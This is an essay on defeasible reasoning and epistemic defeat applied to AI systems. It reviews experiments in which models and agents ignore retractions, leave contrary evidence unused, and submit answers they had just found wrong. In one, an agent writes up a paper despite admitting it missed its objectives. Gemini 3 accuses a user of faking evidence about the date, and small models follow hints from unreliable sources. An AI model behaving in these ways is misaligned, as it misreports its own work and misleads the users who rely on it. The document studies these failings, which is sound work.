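The radar's report is evidence about the lane whether or not the camera has reported anything. The warning about the camera has no effect unless the camera has reported something, because otherwise there is nothing for it to undermine.

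### How OSCAR computes defeat

Pollock also built these ideas into a computer program called OSCAR. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* describes how the program draws conclusions that it can later withdraw. OSCAR receives information about the world as percepts, which are records of how things appear at a given time. A rule called PERCEPTION lets OSCAR infer from a percept that things are as they appear, and gives this inference a strength of 0.98.

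A rule called PERCEPTUAL-RELIABILITY can block that inference when OSCAR has reason to believe that percepts of this kind are right less than 99% of the time in its current circumstances. A stuck camera meets this condition in the example above, since its "clear" reports are right only 90% of the time.

OSCAR keeps a record, called an inference graph, of the arguments it has constructed and of which arguments attack which. It then labels the arguments by two rules:

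1. If an argument has an undefeated attacker, it is defeated.
2. If all of an argument's attackers are defeated, or it has none, it is undefeated.

Suppose OSCAR controls the car. In argument A, it infers from the camera's report that the lane is clear. In argument B, it infers from a diagnostic message that the camera is stuck. B attacks the inference in A, and nothing attacks B, so B is undefeated and A is defeated. If a technician then reports that the diagnostic tool is broken, this supports an argument C that attacks B. C is undefeated, so B is defeated and A is undefeated again.

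The rules sometimes allow more than one labeling. If the camera and the radar give conflicting reports of equal strength, each argument attacks the other, and OSCAR can label either one undefeated and the other defeated. It counts a belief as justified only if the argument for it is undefeated in every such labeling, so neither report justifies a belief about the lane. OSCAR could still use the separate fact that most lanes are clear to conclude that this one probably is.

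Pollock gives an example in which a defeater restores an earlier conclusion. Fred looks red, so OSCAR concludes that Fred is red. OSCAR then learns that it is wearing blue-tinted glasses, and later Fred looks blue. Without the information about the glasses, OSCAR would conclude that Fred had changed color. That information undermines the inference from looking blue to being blue, so OSCAR returns to the conclusion that Fred is red.

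OSCAR can also lose a justified belief by reasoning further, without any new information. Pollock therefore calls a belief justified if it survives the arguments OSCAR has constructed so far, and warranted if it would survive every argument OSCAR could construct from its current inputs. If the diagnostic message has arrived but OSCAR has not yet drawn any conclusion from it, the belief that the lane is clear is still justified but no longer warranted.

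### Defeat in a neural network

No part of an ordinary neural network is labeled "reason" or "defeater". The network turns inputs into numbers and combines them over many steps, and a fault warning may affect the answer through the same connections as the camera image. So we can't find out what functions as a defeater in the network by reading a graph.

We can still test whether a signal works as an undermining defeater. None of these philosophers proposes such a test for neural networks, but one could be based on the table of camera and radar reports. Researchers would run the network with and without the camera report, each time with and without the warning. If the warning works as an undermining defeater, it should greatly reduce the effect of the camera report but change little when there is no camera report. If the warning lowers the network's confidence that the lane is clear by a similar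 amount in both cases, the network is treating it as evidence of an obstacle.

A network might also become less confident after any unusual signal. To rule this out, researchers could send a warning about the rear camera, which should not change the network's beliefs about the lane ahead.

*Undercutting Defeat* (2021) discusses Scott Sturgeon's disputed claim that undermining defeat, unlike rebutting defeat, requires beliefs about what one's belief is or would be based on. For example, a warning about the front camera would be irrelevant to the car's belief about the lane if that belief came from a laser scanner. If Sturgeon is right, a system that does not represent where its beliefs came from cannot have undermining defeaters.

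OSCAR meets this requirement easily, because its inference graph records the basis of each conclusion. A language model can describe the basis of its answers, but the description may be false, as when models cite pictures they never received. A network could learn to respond correctly to warnings about each sensor without representing the basis of its beliefs in any form we could identify. It would then behave as if it had undermining defeaters, and someone who agrees with Sturgeon would have to decide whether that is enough.

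### Goldman's account and the unused sensor

Pollock's definition does not settle when a subject *has* a reason. A fault report in a locked drawer at the factory is surely not a reason the car has, but it is less clear whether a warning stored somewhere in the car's memory is one.

In the 1979 paper that introduced process reliabilism, Goldman answers this question without mentioning reasons. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven years old. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that these memories are false and that he lost the real ones to amnesia. Jones goes on believing the memories anyway. Goldman holds that Jones's beliefs are no longer justified, even though memory is a reliable process. A car is in a similar position if its camera works but it ignores a convincing false alarm that the camera is faulty.

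Goldman's explanation is that Jones could have used a further process, namely taking proper account of what the parents said. In general, a belief has a defeater if the subject has another reliable process available that would have removed the belief, had the subject used it as well. (The process can also be conditionally reliable, as good reasoning is.)

Whether a belief is justified then depends on which processes are available to the subject. Goldman excludes gathering new evidence, because a belief can be justified even if further research would have changed it. He includes recalling evidence the subject already has and working out what it implies. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, suggests reading "available" as covering any process the subject can apply to its current states.

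Goldman's account separates cases that look similar from the outside. Suppose the car believes that the lane is clear, but its radar has detected an object and stored the reading. If the car can compare stored radar readings with camera reports but has not done so, its belief has a defeater, because the comparison would use evidence the car already has. If the radar is instead switched off, the belief has no defeater, because turning the radar on would be gathering new evidence.

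The order of the sensor readings also doesn't matter. *Reliabilism and Defeat* gives the example of Bianca, who ignores one of two measurements. Her belief is unjustified whether she took the ignored measurement first, second or at the same time as the other.

A language model's search tool works like the radar. If the model has not called the tool, any pages it would have found are new evidence. But if the text it is processing already includes a search result saying that its main source is unreliable, it only has to take account of that result. Goldman's restriction seems sensible, because without it a model with a search tool would lose its justification for every belief that some search could have changed, including true beliefs that it would have dropped after reading a misleading page.

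### Beddor's counterexamples

Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, argues that having a reliable process available that would have removed a belief is neither enough to defeat the belief nor necessary for defeating it. To show that it isn't enough, Beddor describes Harry, who sees a tree and believes it is there. Harry is also extremely good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger would have advised in 1975, when Unger was a skeptic. Whenever Harry realizes that Unger would have advised suspending judgment, he does so. Harry therefore has a reliable process available that would have removed his belief in the tree. But he isn't thinking about Unger, and nothing suggests that he is seeing things wrongly, so his belief still seems justified.

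One might reply that the extra process must remove the belief *directly*, while Harry's prediction only leads him to a further step. Beddor answers that we can treat predicting the advice and following it as one process. In another version, the skeptic is right about every other subject and suspends judgment only about trees. Following this skeptic's advice would be a highly reliable way to form beliefs, but merely being able to follow it would not defeat your belief that there is a tree in front of you when you can plainly see one.

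A machine like Harry would be easy to build. A medical model might be able to predict what an absurdly cautious reviewer would say about each diagnosis, and withdraw any diagnosis the reviewer would reject. The model's ability to predict these objections is not evidence against any particular diagnosis.

In Beddor's example against necessity, Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening in the fall. Victor, who runs the department, later tells him that budget cuts have ended the search. Clarence hates Victor so much that no amount of reflection could make him believe anything Victor says. So no available process would have removed Clarence's belief in the job, but Victor's statement still seems to defeat it.

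This second example is more troubling for AI systems. Engineers could write a program that can only accept its camera's reports. If this program received a fault warning, Goldman's account would imply that the warning defeats nothing.

Beddor describes a further problem with defeaters that are themselves defeated. Dina sees a red sculpture in a museum. Steph, who works there, tells her that it is white but lit by red lights. The curator then explains that Steph has confused it with a sculpture in another exhibition. Dina's belief that the sculpture is red seems justified again. But trusting Steph is still a generally reliable process available to Dina, and using it would remove her belief. Goldman's account therefore seems to leave the belief defeated, while OSCAR's rules restore it.

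### Reasons as inputs to reliable processes

Beddor's alternative keeps Pollock's structure but explains reasons in terms of reliability. A state gives a subject a reason to believe p if a reliable process available to the subject tends to produce a belief in p from that state. Further reasons come from applying good reasoning to what the subject already has reason to believe. An undermining defeater is then a reason to believe that the subject's other reasons do not indicate the truth.

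This account gives a better result for Harry. His ability to predict Unger's advice would not lead him to believe there is no tree or that his eyes are unreliable, so it gives him no defeater. Clarence looks harder to explain, because he seems to have no process that would produce a belief from Victor's statement. One could say he has a general ability to learn from what people tell him, and hatred only interferes with it. The program that always accepts its camera's reports may have no such ability.

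Simion objects that too many things count as reasons on Beddor's account. If a device in someone's brain produced a belief in a random encyclopedia entry whenever they saw a cow, the process would be reliable, because nearly all the entries are true. Seeing a cow would then be a reason to believe facts that have nothing to do with cows. The objection is relevant to neural networks because training can connect any input to any output if the connection improves the score. The Covid detector that relied partly on the height of patients' shoulders did well on images from its own collections, but shoulder height doesn't seem to be a reason to believe that someone has Covid.

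Graham and Lyons offer a related account and add that availability comes in degrees. Chuck believes that he has never owned a weapon, but his parents once gave him some throwing stars. If he would remember them after three seconds' thought, his justification is much weaker than if he would need long concentration and a ninja film to remind him. We could apply this to two language models with a known fault in their data. If one mentions the fault whenever a user asks about the data's quality, and the other recalls it only after a very specific prompt, the fault would weaken the first model's justification much more.

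### Systems that never revise

The philosopher John Greco ties defeat to what a person tends to do. As Simion presents his account, a belief in q defeats a person's justification for believing p if the person was already justified in believing p and, when motivated to believe the truth, tends to give up p on coming to believe q.

Simion objects that, on Greco's account, someone so stubborn that they never revise a belief, even when properly motivated, would have no defeaters. Whether a person's justification is defeated should not depend on how stubborn they are. The same objection applies to a program that cannot revise its beliefs. If Greco's account covered such a program, its developers could protect the justification of all its beliefs by deleting the code that responds to faults.

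A defender of Greco could reply that the account does not apply to a program, because a program has no motivation to believe the truth. But then the account could not be used to evaluate the program's beliefs. The defender could also ask what the program would do if its designers had built it to seek the truth. The result is more plausible, but it no longer depends on the tendencies the program actually has.

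Kelp (2022), in *Defeat and proficiencies*, avoids this problem by treating defeat as a loss of competence. Kelp follows Sosa in comparing a justified belief to an archer's competent shot. Suppose an archer learns that a strong wind is blowing from the right but still aims straight at the bullseye. The shot is not competent, even though the archer is using an ability that would have worked on a calm day.

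Kelp explains this by pointing out that every ability has a range. A basketball player who shoots well from beside the basket does not make a competent attempt by using the same technique from the middle of the court. Learning about the wind puts the archer's shot outside the range of the ability to hit the target by aiming straight at it. Similarly, someone who learns that most of the animals in a pen are disguised mules can no longer competently judge by looking that one of them is a zebra.

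The car's ability to judge lanes from camera reports also works only under certain conditions. Once the car has learned that its camera may be stuck, relying on the camera as before is no longer competent, even if the car can't do anything else. Similarly, an archer who can't adjust for wind does not shoot competently in a known wind. The car's inability to adjust therefore does not protect its belief from defeat.

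Kelp also distinguishes defeaters from other reasons against belief. A defeater must be evidence that the attempt fails. An offer of money for not believing that there is a laptop on the table is a reason of a kind, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false or badly formed. By this standard, an instruction not to discuss a medical drug gives a language model a reason to stay silent but does not defeat its beliefs about the drug.

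Evidence of failure is not always enough either. If the animals are disguised mules but a visitor does not suspect it, Kelp allows that the visitor's belief may still be justified. A defeater takes away competence only if it is proper for the subject to have that defeater. Anything the subject knows meets this condition, so a warning that the car has registered can count. Whether a defeater can count when the system never registers it is a separate question.

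### A fault flag that nothing reads

Suppose the camera's software detects that the picture has not changed for ten seconds and sets a flag, a stored value that marks a fault. The car's route planner never reads the flag. An investigator who found the flag after a crash might well say that the car "had evidence" that its camera was stuck.

The flag is evidence of a fault in the sense that it reliably indicates one. Beddor points out that the number of rings in a tree can be evidence of its age in this sense without anyone possessing that evidence. The tree does not have a reason to believe anything about its age merely because the rings are inside it. Likewise, the flag being inside the car does little to show that the car has a reason to believe there is a fault, which depends on whether the car can use the flag.

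The accounts agree about some versions of the case and disagree about others. The table assumes that the car can have beliefs and that the flag is accurate.

| Situation | Goldman | Greco | Beddor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car registers that its camera is stuck, but its program can't revise beliefs about the lane | No defeater | No defeater | Defeater |
| The car could run a routine that reads the flag and withdraws the belief, but does not run it | Defeater | No defeater | Defeater |
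| No later component can read the flag | No defeater | No defeater | No defeater |
| A search tool could find a recall notice for the camera, but the car has not called it | No defeater | No defeater | No defeater |

Beddor's verdicts seem the most plausible. A car that has registered the fault has a reason to distrust its camera, whatever its program then does. A routine that the car can run at any time is like a memory that a person could easily recall. If nothing in the car can read the flag, only the investigator can use it, and the car doesn't have that evidence, just as a patient doesn't have the evidence in an unexamined blood sample.

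OSCAR's two standards, justification and warrant, give a similar result. If the flag is among OSCAR's inputs but OSCAR has not yet reasoned about it, the belief that the lane is clear is justified for the moment but not warranted. If the flag never becomes an input, the belief can be both justified and warranted.

In a neural network, it is harder to say whether a later component can read a signal, since a probe may find information that the network cannot use. Veikherman and colleagues corrected some of two models' errors by redirecting the models' attention. In those cases, the models could use the evidence they had encoded, but only with outside help. If availability comes in degrees, that evidence was available to them to some extent. For the errors that remained, it is unclear whether the evidence was available at all.

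## How current systems respond to evidence against their own sources

A system can respond badly to a defeater by failing to register it, by registering it but keeping its answer, or by giving up an answer it still has good grounds for. Recent experiments have found cases of each. Few of the researchers were testing theories of defeat, so connecting their results to those theories takes some interpretation.

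### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper for unreliable data, the retraction is an undermining defeater, although other studies may still support the paper's main claim.

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The study used 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted or withdrawn about 150 of them, and most of the others had corrections, replacements or published concerns. The researchers gave the model each paper's title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the quality of the research. None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, and 73% of the papers had average scores between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

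They also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. One claim the model endorsed, about the earliest known species of cheetah, rested on a forged fossil and came from a paper retracted in 2012. The model was more careful about some health claims, including three about Covid.

These results don't show whether the model had no record of the retractions or had one and didn't use it. Serious concerns about all but eight of the papers were public before its training cutoff, so it could have learned of them. The researchers accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and the model gave them average scores of 1.01 and 1.13 out of 4. This may mean the model can use a notice when the prompt includes it, but a notice would score low as research anyway.

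Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models directly about 161 prominent retracted papers. The models ran offline. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B recognized 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 16%, and DeepSeek R1 12%. All three recognized 14 of the same papers, where chance would predict less than one, so they had retained some information about retractions from training. But even when the models correctly recognized a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it.

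When a model answered that a paper had not been retracted, it often explained that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. This is a poor inference, because an abstract written before publication cannot mention a later retraction.

Given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 valid papers, the three models wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.06% of usable answers. Suppose journals have retracted a tenth of the papers on a reading list, and a model recognizes 18% of those retractions and wrongly flags 0.06% of the other papers. If the model flags a paper, the probability that it was retracted rises from 10% to about 97%, so the warning is worth heeding. If the model doesn't flag it, the probability only falls to 8.4%, which is very little reassurance.

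Gemma had the opposite problem when Thelwall asked it whether valid papers contained "clear errors". It answered yes for at least 97% of the papers it assessed from each of eight journals. Thelwall checked some of these claims and found that they were sometimes wrong and sometimes about trivial slips. Because Gemma almost always answered yes, its answers provide little information about which papers have errors, like readings from a stuck sensor.

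Online tools can look up whether a paper has been retracted, but not reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, a tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, and answer whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did all of this correctly for eight papers, while the three tools designed for researchers did so for none. This measure is strict, since a single mistake counted as a failure for that paper. Still, SciSpace, one of the three research tools, included the retracted paper in its topic overview without a warning in eight of 15 cases.

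### Results that agents collect but do not use

A retraction may never reach a model in a form it can use. An agent that runs its own experiments receives the results directly, so ignoring them is harder to excuse.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. The study covered more than 25,000 runs, but its analysis of reasoning used a sample of 626 transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the hypotheses, tests and evidence in each transcript and the connections between them. Human experts who checked 25 transcripts agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels.

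Two figures from this analysis are easy to misread. The researchers report that agents ignored evidence in 68% of transcripts, meaning that each of those transcripts contained some evidence that the agent collected and never used. The figure is not the share of all evidence that agents ignored. They also report "refutation-driven belief revision" in 26% of transcripts, meaning that evidence led the agent to replace a hypothesis at least once. The other 74% can include runs in which the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision.

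| Share of transcripts with at least one case | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected but never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Evidence leading to a new hypothesis | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude performed best on the tasks overall, but it left evidence unused in more transcripts than any other system. It also revised hypotheses in the most transcripts. One reason for both may be that it tended to make more tool calls, which gave it more results to use or ignore. Unused evidence was more common in routine work (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), though ignoring some results in routine work is probably harmless.

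Unresolved contradictions are closer to ignored defeaters. In one run, Claude proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of that ester showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. Claude concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the ester as its final answer because simulations can contain errors. A simulation error would undermine the contrary evidence, but the number of hydrogen atoms follows from the proposed structure, so such an error is a poor explanation of the mismatch.

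Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents better context by inserting the first steps of a successful run into their history. In routine work, one or two steps were enough to improve results. When identifying compounds and ions or planning chemical syntheses, agents improved only when they received almost the whole successful run. The software that connected the model to its tools made little difference, although the researchers tried only two simple versions.

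*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a more demanding protocol that requires an agent to record its hypotheses, tests, evidence and beliefs. Agents that only planned their work went from evidence to further hypotheses or tests without stating and updating a belief. Agents that followed the protocol linked every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. Such a record makes it easier to find an ignored defeater, though an agent can keep good records and still draw bad conclusions.

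Newer agents can have similar problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested agents on open research problems and found that some accepted results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that it had not met its scientific objectives but wrote its paper anyway.

### Withdrawn data and reversed data

A transcript cannot prove that an agent's answer depended on the evidence, so Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, changed the evidence and ran the same agents again. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence favored a different answer.

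Agents running on three Claude models got 95% of the questions right with the original data, but they got 83% right with no data. When the evidence was missing, they said in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. One agent, asked which gene identified a certain type of cell, noted that PECAM1 was not in the dataset but chose it anyway as "the only option left". When the data pointed to a different answer, the agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

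Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting". But not every case is a mistake. Each run started afresh, so an agent that received the incomplete data had never seen the missing evidence. If it remembered from training that PECAM1 marks these cells, the gap in the data undermined only the claim that *this dataset* supports the answer, not the memory itself. The format also forced the agents to choose an answer. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, agents gave the original answer less than half as often, and their accuracy on the original data did not fall.

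Keeping the original answer is harder to excuse when the data were reversed. The reversed data were a rebutting defeater for whatever the agent remembered. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary. The agent reported that the data fully supported the original answer in only 13% of the runs that kept it, so agents often seem to have detected that something was wrong.

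Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, so the agents could not rely on what they remembered about each gene.

| Result for the Claude agents | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without data | 87% | 27% |
| Runs that followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |

The agents could therefore analyze the reversed data well, but when it had real names they often relied on memory instead, much as the image models relied on the usual color of bananas. The sample is small, because only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be decided from the data, and Zhang and Li excluded four of those. The two GPT models they tested showed the same pattern.

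Ordinary tests can hide the problem or even encourage it. If a benchmark edits the data but still scores against the original answer, an agent that ignores the edit can get full marks. AI graders given the original answer made the same mistake, but did much better when Zhang and Li told them to grade whether the agent's answer followed from the data.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. According to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*, the model insisted that it was 2024 and accused Karpathy of tricking it with fake images and search results. Its training data ended in 2024, and its search tool was off. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date and apologized when Karpathy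 turned the tool on.

Gemini responded to Karpathy's evidence by treating it as forged. The claim of forgery would have been an undermining defeater if there had been any reason to believe it. Some suspicion was reasonable, since users do sometimes fake images.

The model's confidence that the year was 2024 was less reasonable. People use models for months or years after their training data ends, so it should have doubted that date even before Karpathy showed it any evidence.

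A model can reason perfectly about evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion if it starts with a poor estimate. Suppose Karpathy's evidence was 20 times as likely if the year was 2025 as if it was 2024. A model that starts with a 1% probability for 2025 should raise it to only about 17%, and forgery might then seem the better explanation. A model that starts at 80% should end at about 99%.

Turning on the search tool gave the model a different input channel that was harder for a user to manipulate, though not necessarily a new kind of evidence, since Karpathy had already shown it search results. The model was right to trust results from its own tool more than results a user had supplied.

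Users have reported similar behavior from other versions. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in its web app but not in Google's AI Studio. Another user replied that the app gives the model tools that can look up the date. A third had shared a picture from a security camera, and the model said the year on it was wrong. The user played along and eventually got the model to accept that the picture came from the future, but it still did not correct its belief about the current year. In a later post, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes a coding agent that invented web links and treated 2026 as the future, while the Gemini web app supplied working links. These are anecdotes, but they fit the explanation that access to current information makes the difference.

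### Giving up answers that still have support

Models can also revise too readily. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open models to choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. After the model answers B, the user withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The right answer is still B, because B has the highest score.

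In general, if E is the original evidence and R is the part that the user withdraws, an answer remains justified if it follows from

E′ = E \ R

which is the evidence that remains. Withdrawing a statement is different from asserting that it is false, and neither is automatically a reason to reject a conclusion that it supported.

Park and colleagues tested cases where the original answer was still right and cases where it was not. They also adapted three existing tests, one about tracking changing situations (bAbI) and two about logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table shows average accuracy when the models answered without first reasoning in writing.

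| Test | Before the withdrawal | After, if the original answer was still right | After, if a different answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

In the candidate test, the models often responded to an undermining defeater as if it were a rebutting one. They lost one reason for choosing B and treated this as a reason against B, a mistake that appears in some of their written explanations. The 93.1% is therefore weaker evidence of good reasoning than it looks. A model that excluded B after every withdrawal and chose the best remaining candidate would score 100% when the answer should change and 0% when it should not. But the models did not revise too readily on every test. On bAbI, they did somewhat worse when the answer should have changed than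 when it should have stayed the same.

When the original answer was still right, reasoning briefly before answering raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% in the candidate cases and also helped on the other three tests. Telling the models to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy in these cases by only about three percentage points on average across the four tests.

Training made a much larger difference, raising Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 17.1% to 99.8% on the candidate cases where the answer should stay the same. But training on the candidate test raised average accuracy on such cases in the other tests by only two to six points. The models may have learned to pass the candidate test without learning to reassess evidence in general. All ten models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

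*ArgGYM* (2026) explicitly tests the distinction between kinds of defeat. A model receives a set of premises and rules and must identify each point where the support for a claim fails. *ArgGYM* uses "undermining" more narrowly than Pollock defines it, to mean only an attack on a premise. It calls an attack on a rule of inference "undercutting" and an attack on a conclusion "rebutting". Withdrawing B's priority removes a premise, while a warning that a camera is stuck attacks the step from the camera's report to a conclusion about the road. Some questions also include a reply that appears to answer a defeater but doesn't remove it. A model could do well on such questions and still, like people, ignore a warning while working on something else.

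### Hints from a dog and from a liar

A user can also change a model's answer by offering a worthless opinion. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions. They sampled hundreds of answers to each question to measure how much a hint changed the probability that the model would choose the suggested answer, correct or not.

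In small models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the dog's hint raised the log-odds of an answer by at least 2 on average. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), so a shift of 2 would raise an answer's probability from 25% to about 71%.

The researchers then told the models how accurate the source of a hint was. Suppose a source picks the right answer out of four with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. A hint toward an answer is then 3r / (1 − r) times as likely if that answer is right as if another particular answer is right. By Bayes' rule, the hint should change the answer's log-odds by

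Δ = log(3r / (1 − r))

If a source is 25% accurate, the change should be zero, because the source does no better than chance. Learning this is a pure undermining defeater for the source's hint. Below 25%, the change should be negative, because a hint from a source that does worse than chance is evidence against the suggested answer.

Both Qwen and Gemma moved toward the suggested answer even when the source's stated accuracy was 25% or 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but increased it by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. The models used the information about the source but gave it far too little weight.

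Explicit warnings not to trust a source reduced its influence but did not remove it. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the suggested answer's log-odds by about 0.44 on average, enough to raise a probability of 25% to 34%. A professor's hint that the answer was *not* X lowered the log-odds of X by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models therefore responded properly to a direct denial but had trouble judging how much weight to give an unreliable source's hint.

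The models in this study had only about 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may weigh sources better. Guo and colleagues also suggest how training could produce the problem. They trained a small network on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following hints from an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, although it responded more strongly to the informative one. The experiment does not show that the problem arose this way in Qwen or Gemma.

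## Evidence the system should have registered but did not

In most of these experiments, the model received the warning, the hint or the altered data but handled it badly. Evidence can also seem to matter when it never reaches the believer. In *Thought, Selections*, Harman (1973) describes three people who have well-grounded true beliefs but seem to lack knowledge because of misleading evidence they have not come across.

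A library detective recognizes Tom as he steals a book, and testifies to it at a hearing. After the detective leaves, Tom's mother testifies that Tom was thousands of miles away and has an identical twin called Buck. Nobody there knows she is lying. Donald is spending the summer in Italy, as he told a friend he would. To mislead the friend, he arranges for letters to arrive from San Francisco saying that he has moved there, and two of them lie unopened in the friend's mail. Jill reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. Everyone except Jill has heard about a television announcement by the leader's associates that the bullet killed someone else.

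Harman pairs each case with a version in which the misleading evidence exists, but knowledge seems to survive.

| Belief | Knowledge seems lost if | Knowledge seems to survive if |
|---|---|---|
| Tom stole the book | People at the hearing may believe Tom's mother | Everyone at the hearing knows that she is a pathological liar and that Buck does not exist |
| Donald is in Italy | The letters are in the friend's mail | Donald writes the letters but never sends them |
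| The leader is dead | The public has heard the announcement | A saboteur cuts the wire to the transmitter, so only people in the studio hear it |

The right-hand column rules out the simple explanation that people know something only if no evidence exists that would remove their justification if they learned of it. Such evidence exists for almost any belief. Suppose ticket 417 will win next week's lottery. Then the statement "either ticket 417 will win or Donald is not in Italy" is true. Someone who learned only that this statement is true should conclude that Donald is probably not in Italy, because any one ticket is very unlikely to win.

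Harman admits he has no general account of what separates the two columns. He proposes that anyone who infers a conclusion also infers, usually without saying so, that no undermining evidence of the relevant kind exists. When that second conclusion is false, the reasoning rests partly on a falsehood and can't produce knowledge. Harman finds support in science, where good researchers accept a result only if they have some reason to think that no undiscovered evidence would overturn it.

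A language model could easily be in Jill's position, though Harman was not writing about machines. Suppose a newspaper publishes a true story and later withdraws it under political pressure, and the withdrawal becomes widely known. A model whose training data ends after the publication but before the withdrawal would have the story without the withdrawal. If Jill does not know that the leader is dead, it is hard to see why the model would know that the story is true.

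Harman also argues that knowing something does not entitle people to decide in advance to ignore all evidence against it. They can infer from what they know that any such evidence is misleading, but new evidence can take away the knowledge on which this inference depends. Gemini 3 made a similar mistake when it dismissed Karpathy's evidence about the date. Even a model that was right about the year would not be entitled to treat all future evidence against its belief as forged.

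It is less clear whether Jill's belief is still *justified*. Goldberg (2024) notes in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that Harman regarded these as Gettier cases, in which a justified true belief falls short of knowledge, but argues that this position is not viable. Either the evidence has no effect on Jill's knowledge, and we need to explain why so many people feel that she does not know, or it removes her knowledge by defeating her justification. If it removes her knowledge in this way, then evidence that someone never registered can defeat justification.

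### A scientist who does not listen and a doctor who does not read

Simion defends defeaters of this kind with two examples. In the first, Bill, a scientist, is so convinced that women are not worth listening to that he stops paying attention when they talk about science. His colleague Mary, a leading expert, tells him that his experiment was seriously flawed and presents conclusive evidence, but Bill takes in none of it and goes on believing his result. In the second, a doctor close to retirement who stopped following medical research long ago still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers, although it is now common knowledge that bacteria cause them.

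Neither belief seems justified. Gerry's doctor said years ago that stress causes ulcers, and Gerry, a layperson, has believed it ever since. Gerry's belief is as false as the doctor's, but Simion holds that it is still justified.

Simion calls something an "external defeater" if the subject should have registered it psychologically but did not. Other philosophers, including Jennifer Lackey, speak of normative defeaters. For Lackey, these are doubts or beliefs that people ought to have, given the evidence available to them, and that count against something they believe. On theories based only on what a subject has already taken in, such as Graham and Lyons's, there is no defeater in Bill's case. Anyone who thinks there is one has to explain what makes it true that Bill *should* have listened.

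Richard Feldman has suggested that the failure in some of these cases may be moral. Simion replies that Bill's belief would seem just as unjustified if he ignored every colleague who told him about a mistake, so sexism is not essential to the failure. Moral and epistemic verdicts can also differ. Someone who can't believe a friend committed a crime, despite all the evidence, may be admirably loyal but still be making an epistemic mistake. A moral explanation would help little with AI systems, since few people think an image classifier can be morally at fault.

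Goldberg's explanation is that society legitimately expects doctors to keep up with research, so a doctor who doesn't is not justified in the resulting beliefs. Nobody expects this of Gerry. The idea would extend easily to AI, because people expect more of a system that advises hospitals than of one that writes birthday poems.

Simion objects that expectations can be illegitimate, such as the expectation in many societies that women do most of the housework. Goldberg answers that legitimate expectations come from practices of sharing information and acting together that we would be irrational to abandon. But distrusting women and Black people might serve those purposes in some society, and Simion argues that ignoring their testimony there would still be an epistemic failure. Goldberg has also suggested that only expectations that reliably lead to true beliefs count. Simion responds with a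 version of Bill's case in which society has excluded women from education so thoroughly that ignoring them does reliably lead to true beliefs. Bill has no idea of this, and his belief still seems unjustified.

Expectations of AI systems have the same weakness. Some users expect a chatbot to agree with them, but this doesn't make it proper for the chatbot to overlook evidence that they are wrong.

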